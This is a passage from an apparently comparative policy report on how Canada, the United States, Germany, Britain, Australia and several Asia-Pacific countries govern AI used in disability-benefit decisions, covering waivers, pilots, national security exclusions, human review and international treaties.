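Canada and the United States both allow exceptions, but different people grant them. According to the Government of Canada, a department that cannot meet a requirement must explain why to the Enterprise Architecture Review Board, a government-wide body. In the United States, the agency's own chief AI officer can waive a safeguard, and must certify each year that the waiver is still valid. The Canadian board has less to gain from launching a system on time than the American officer does, but it also knows the system less well.

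Suppose the agency first tries the model on 500 real claims. Canada's directive covers the trial once the outputs contribute to decisions about real people. OMB exempts pilots from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency must still apply the practices as far as practicable and, where possible, let people opt in or out. The exemption makes it easier to learn from a small trial, but a claimant wrongly refused during the pilot loses as much income as one wrongly refused after it.

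Fines do little to deter public bodies in any country compared here. German law bars data protection fines against public authorities. Britain's regulator can fine a department but has mostly preferred public reprimands since 2022, partly because a fine takes money from public services. An agency is more likely to lose an appeal than to be fined, and a lost appeal corrects one decision but may leave the model running.

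### Changing the case

Small changes to the system, or to the agency that runs it, alter some of these answers:

| | Canada | United States | Germany | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The model only ranks files for checking** | Still applies | Still presumed high-impact if it looks for fraud | Automated-decision rules apply only if selection itself has a significant effect | Automated-decision safeguards apply only if selection itself has a significant effect | Applies if the ranking materially influences decisions |
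| **It approves claims but never refuses them** | Still applies, perhaps at a lower level | Still applies | Lawful for cases that need no official | Still an automated decision | Still applies |
| **The agency serves national security** | Outside the directive, but officials should follow what they can | Largely outside the memo | Outside the AI Act and GDPR | A weaker test applies to the intelligence services | Outside the policy |

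The EU AI Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A model that ranks claimants' files by personal characteristics would probably stay on the list, even if its supplier argued that ranking is only preparatory work. The Act can exempt preparatory work, but not when a listed system profiles people.

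OMB's memo includes among the risks of AI a system that "silently declines to take an action". The ranking could create this risk if the agency relies on checks to find people it has underpaid, because a low-ranked claimant may never learn that she missed an increase. However, this wording describes what counts as a risk, and the minimum practices apply only to uses that meet the separate definition of high-impact.

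None of the five sets of rules exempts a system because it only approves claims. In Canada, software at level III could not grant a claim alone, even if no claimant would object. The department could complete a new assessment for a system that only approves. With no refusals, the answers about harm and reversibility should produce a lower score, and if the score fell to level II, the software could approve claims automatically. In Germany, the agency could start with straightforward renewals, where no new medical question arises.

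National security exclusions change the most answers, and governments define them differently. The Australian Government's *Implementation* (2025) excludes some agencies entirely, such as the Australian Signals Directorate, but excludes the Department of Home Affairs and the federal police only in their intelligence role. The policy would therefore still cover an ordinary visa system at Home Affairs. OMB excludes AI that is part of a national security system and exempts the intelligence agencies from the high-impact safeguards.

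Canada also excludes national security systems but asks departments to comply except where a requirement could reasonably cause harm. It suggests that some departments could still publish an impact assessment, because the questionnaire is designed to avoid revealing sensitive information. This is a sensible default because it makes officials justify each omission separately, although people outside government can't easily check whether they do.

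British police forces may withhold the usual notice of an automated decision, and the chance to contest it, for reasons such as protecting an investigation or national security. The force must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement, because the person affected cannot object to a decision she doesn't know about. Benefit agencies could borrow the idea for fraud checks that they need to keep confidential.

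### South Korea, Japan, Singapore and New Zealand

**South Korea** has a binding statute, the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. It counts AI as high-impact if it can significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in listed fields. One of these is decision-making by public bodies that affects people, including checks on their eligibility for public services, and the disability model fits this closely. Businesses that provide high-impact AI must manage its risks, arrange for people to supervise it, and document what they did. They must also prepare to explain its results and main criteria, as far as this is technically possible.

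The Act does not require a person to approve each decision. It is also unclear who would have these duties for the disability model. A public body can count as an AI business, but one that only uses a supplier's product in its own work may count as a user, which would leave the main duties with the supplier. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly US$20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

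An older Korean law, the General Act on Public Administration, matters more to the claimant. Article 20 lets authorities make fully automated decisions, including with AI, only where a statute provides for it and the decision involves no discretion. Judging a fluctuating illness probably does involve discretion. However, the article doesn't apply if a caseworker signs the model's draft, because the decision is then no longer fully automated.

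**Japan** relies on the Digital Agency's May 2025 administrative guideline for buying and using generative AI. Ministries are expected to follow it, but it is not a statute and carries no penalties of its own. Each ministry appoints a chief AI officer, and an expert board advises on high-risk uses. To judge whether a use is high-risk, staff consider who will use the system, what the work is, what data the system handles, and whether an official assesses the output before anyone relies on it.

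Human review can therefore lower a system's risk rating in Japan, whereas under OMB's definition AI can be high-impact with or without it. This gives Japanese agencies a reason to involve a reviewer, but the rating is the same even if that person hardly reads the draft. As first issued, the guideline also covered only systems that generate text. It would apply to the language model that drafts the refusal, but not to the statistical model whose low score led to it.

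**Singapore** governs its agencies mostly through internal rules. Its data protection statute does not apply to public agencies, which instead follow the Public Sector (Governance) Act 2018 and internal instruction manuals. The manuals bind officials, but only parts of them are public, so outsiders cannot be sure when a person must approve a benefit decision. GovTech's Public Sector AI Playbook is practical guidance for officials and gives claimants no rights.

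Singapore's general AI governance framework, last revised in 2020, is more specific about the role of people. Under the framework, organisations should consider how likely and how severe a harm would be, then choose whether a person approves each decision, supervises the system or stays out of the process. The framework is voluntary and mainly meant for companies, but a public agency could sensibly use the same method. By that method, wrongly refusing a disability claim is a severe enough harm to justify human approval of each decision, unless the agency can show that such errors are very rare.

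**New Zealand** published its Public Service AI Framework in early 2025. The framework is non-binding guidance, and each agency remains responsible for its own systems. It recommends oversight by accountable people with suitable authority and capability, which is close to what a reviewer needs to be useful. But it doesn't specify when such a person must make the decision.

An earlier New Zealand document, the Algorithm Charter of 2020, is more useful to the claimant. Agencies that sign it promise to explain what role people play in decisions informed by algorithms, and to provide a way to challenge those decisions. Signing is voluntary, but a claimant could quote these promises in a complaint to the Ombudsman, who can ask why the agency did not keep them.

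### What governments have agreed on

The most widely shared text is the OECD's Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, adopted in 2019 and last updated in 2024. Every country in this comparison except Singapore is an OECD member, and New Zealand based its framework on the OECD's principles. The recommendation calls for human agency and oversight, enough information for people to challenge harmful outputs, and ways to override, repair or shut down a system that causes undue harm. It isn't legally binding. Canada requires a human decision for some systems and the United States does not, yet both can claim to follow the recommendation.

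The *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would bind the countries that ratify it. It was drawn up by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and Eunews (2024) described it as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. The convention covers public authorities and companies acting for them. It requires each country to have oversight suited to the risk, a process for assessing and reducing harm, and an independent body to supervise compliance.

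The convention does not require a person to make any particular decision, but its article on remedies goes further than some national rules. People should receive enough information to contest decisions "made or substantially informed" by a system that could significantly affect human rights. If the disability model meets that threshold, the wording covers a refusal that the model drafted and a caseworker signed. Britain's automated-decision safeguards might not cover that refusal, so ratification could require Britain to tell such claimants more. Governments would keep some discretion, because the duty to provide remedies depends on their other international obligations and their own legal systems.

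The Council of Europe's AI convention is not yet in force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including Canada, Japan, Britain and the United States, but not Australia, South Korea, Singapore or New Zealand. Only the EU has ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). It will take effect about three months after it has five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU's ratification does not count towards those three because the EU is not a member state. The Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) records no further ratifications in the first weeks of November.

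Countries need not apply even this treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international human rights law. The treaty does not cover national defence at all.

### Why the answers differ

The rules differ first because of administrative law, much of which predates today's AI. German and Korean lawmakers treat discretion as a reason to involve an official. British and Australian lawmakers wanted computers to process millions of routine payments, and gave computers the power to decide without distinguishing easy questions from hard ones. That made sense when the software mostly applied fixed rates. The same wording could now also cover a model that estimates how ill someone is, which lawmakers in the 1990s probably did not have in mind.

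Countries also divide control differently between central government and individual agencies. In Canada, a central office oversees compliance and can ask for documentary evidence. American and Australian agencies make more of the important judgements themselves. Britain has central guidance and a data protection regulator, but no regulator whose main job is government AI. Mackenzie-Gray Scott proposes a public authority with enforcement powers that would be independent of government and industry and answer to Parliament. Allison Gardner, a Labour MP, writes in a foreword to his paper that her party promised AI legislation in its 2024 manifesto and has not yet produced it.

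Some of the remaining differences come from how much weight governments give to rapid adoption. OMB tells agencies to "lean forward" and cut bureaucratic bottlenecks, and its pilot exemption fits that aim. British public bodies have signed more than 1,500 AI contracts worth a reported £3.35 billion, according to Mackenzie-Gray Scott, and delays become expensive once the money is committed. But a government can push adoption without loosening its safeguards. Canada set up a network with other G7 countries to speed up public-sector AI in the same year that it strengthened its directive's requirements for testing and senior accountability.

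### Comparing rules and comparing practice

The tables compare what governments have written down, which is much easier to find than what their staff do. In *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, the legal charity JUSTICE (2021) reported that Britain's benefits department said it made no automated decisions and used automation only to replace rule-based steps in processing a claim. But JUSTICE found that automation was leading to significant errors in many cases, and that a lack of transparency made it hard to understand why. A comparison based on the department's legal position would have placed even those cases outside the rules on automated decisions.

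A country's oversight can also be better in practice than its rules require. An Australian agency with no duty to involve a person might still give an experienced caseworker an hour to review each doubtful claim. A Canadian department at level III must have a person decide, but the directive sets no minimum time for reading the file. The claimant with the thin medical record could therefore be better off in Australia.

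To find out, researchers would have to run the kind of reviewer test that Green proposes in several countries, using the same claims but each country's usual software, screens and deadlines. Because benefit rules differ, each country would need its own panel to decide the correct answers. The institutes that already run joint tests of AI models could organise the study, but benefit agencies would have to agree to let their reviewers be tested.
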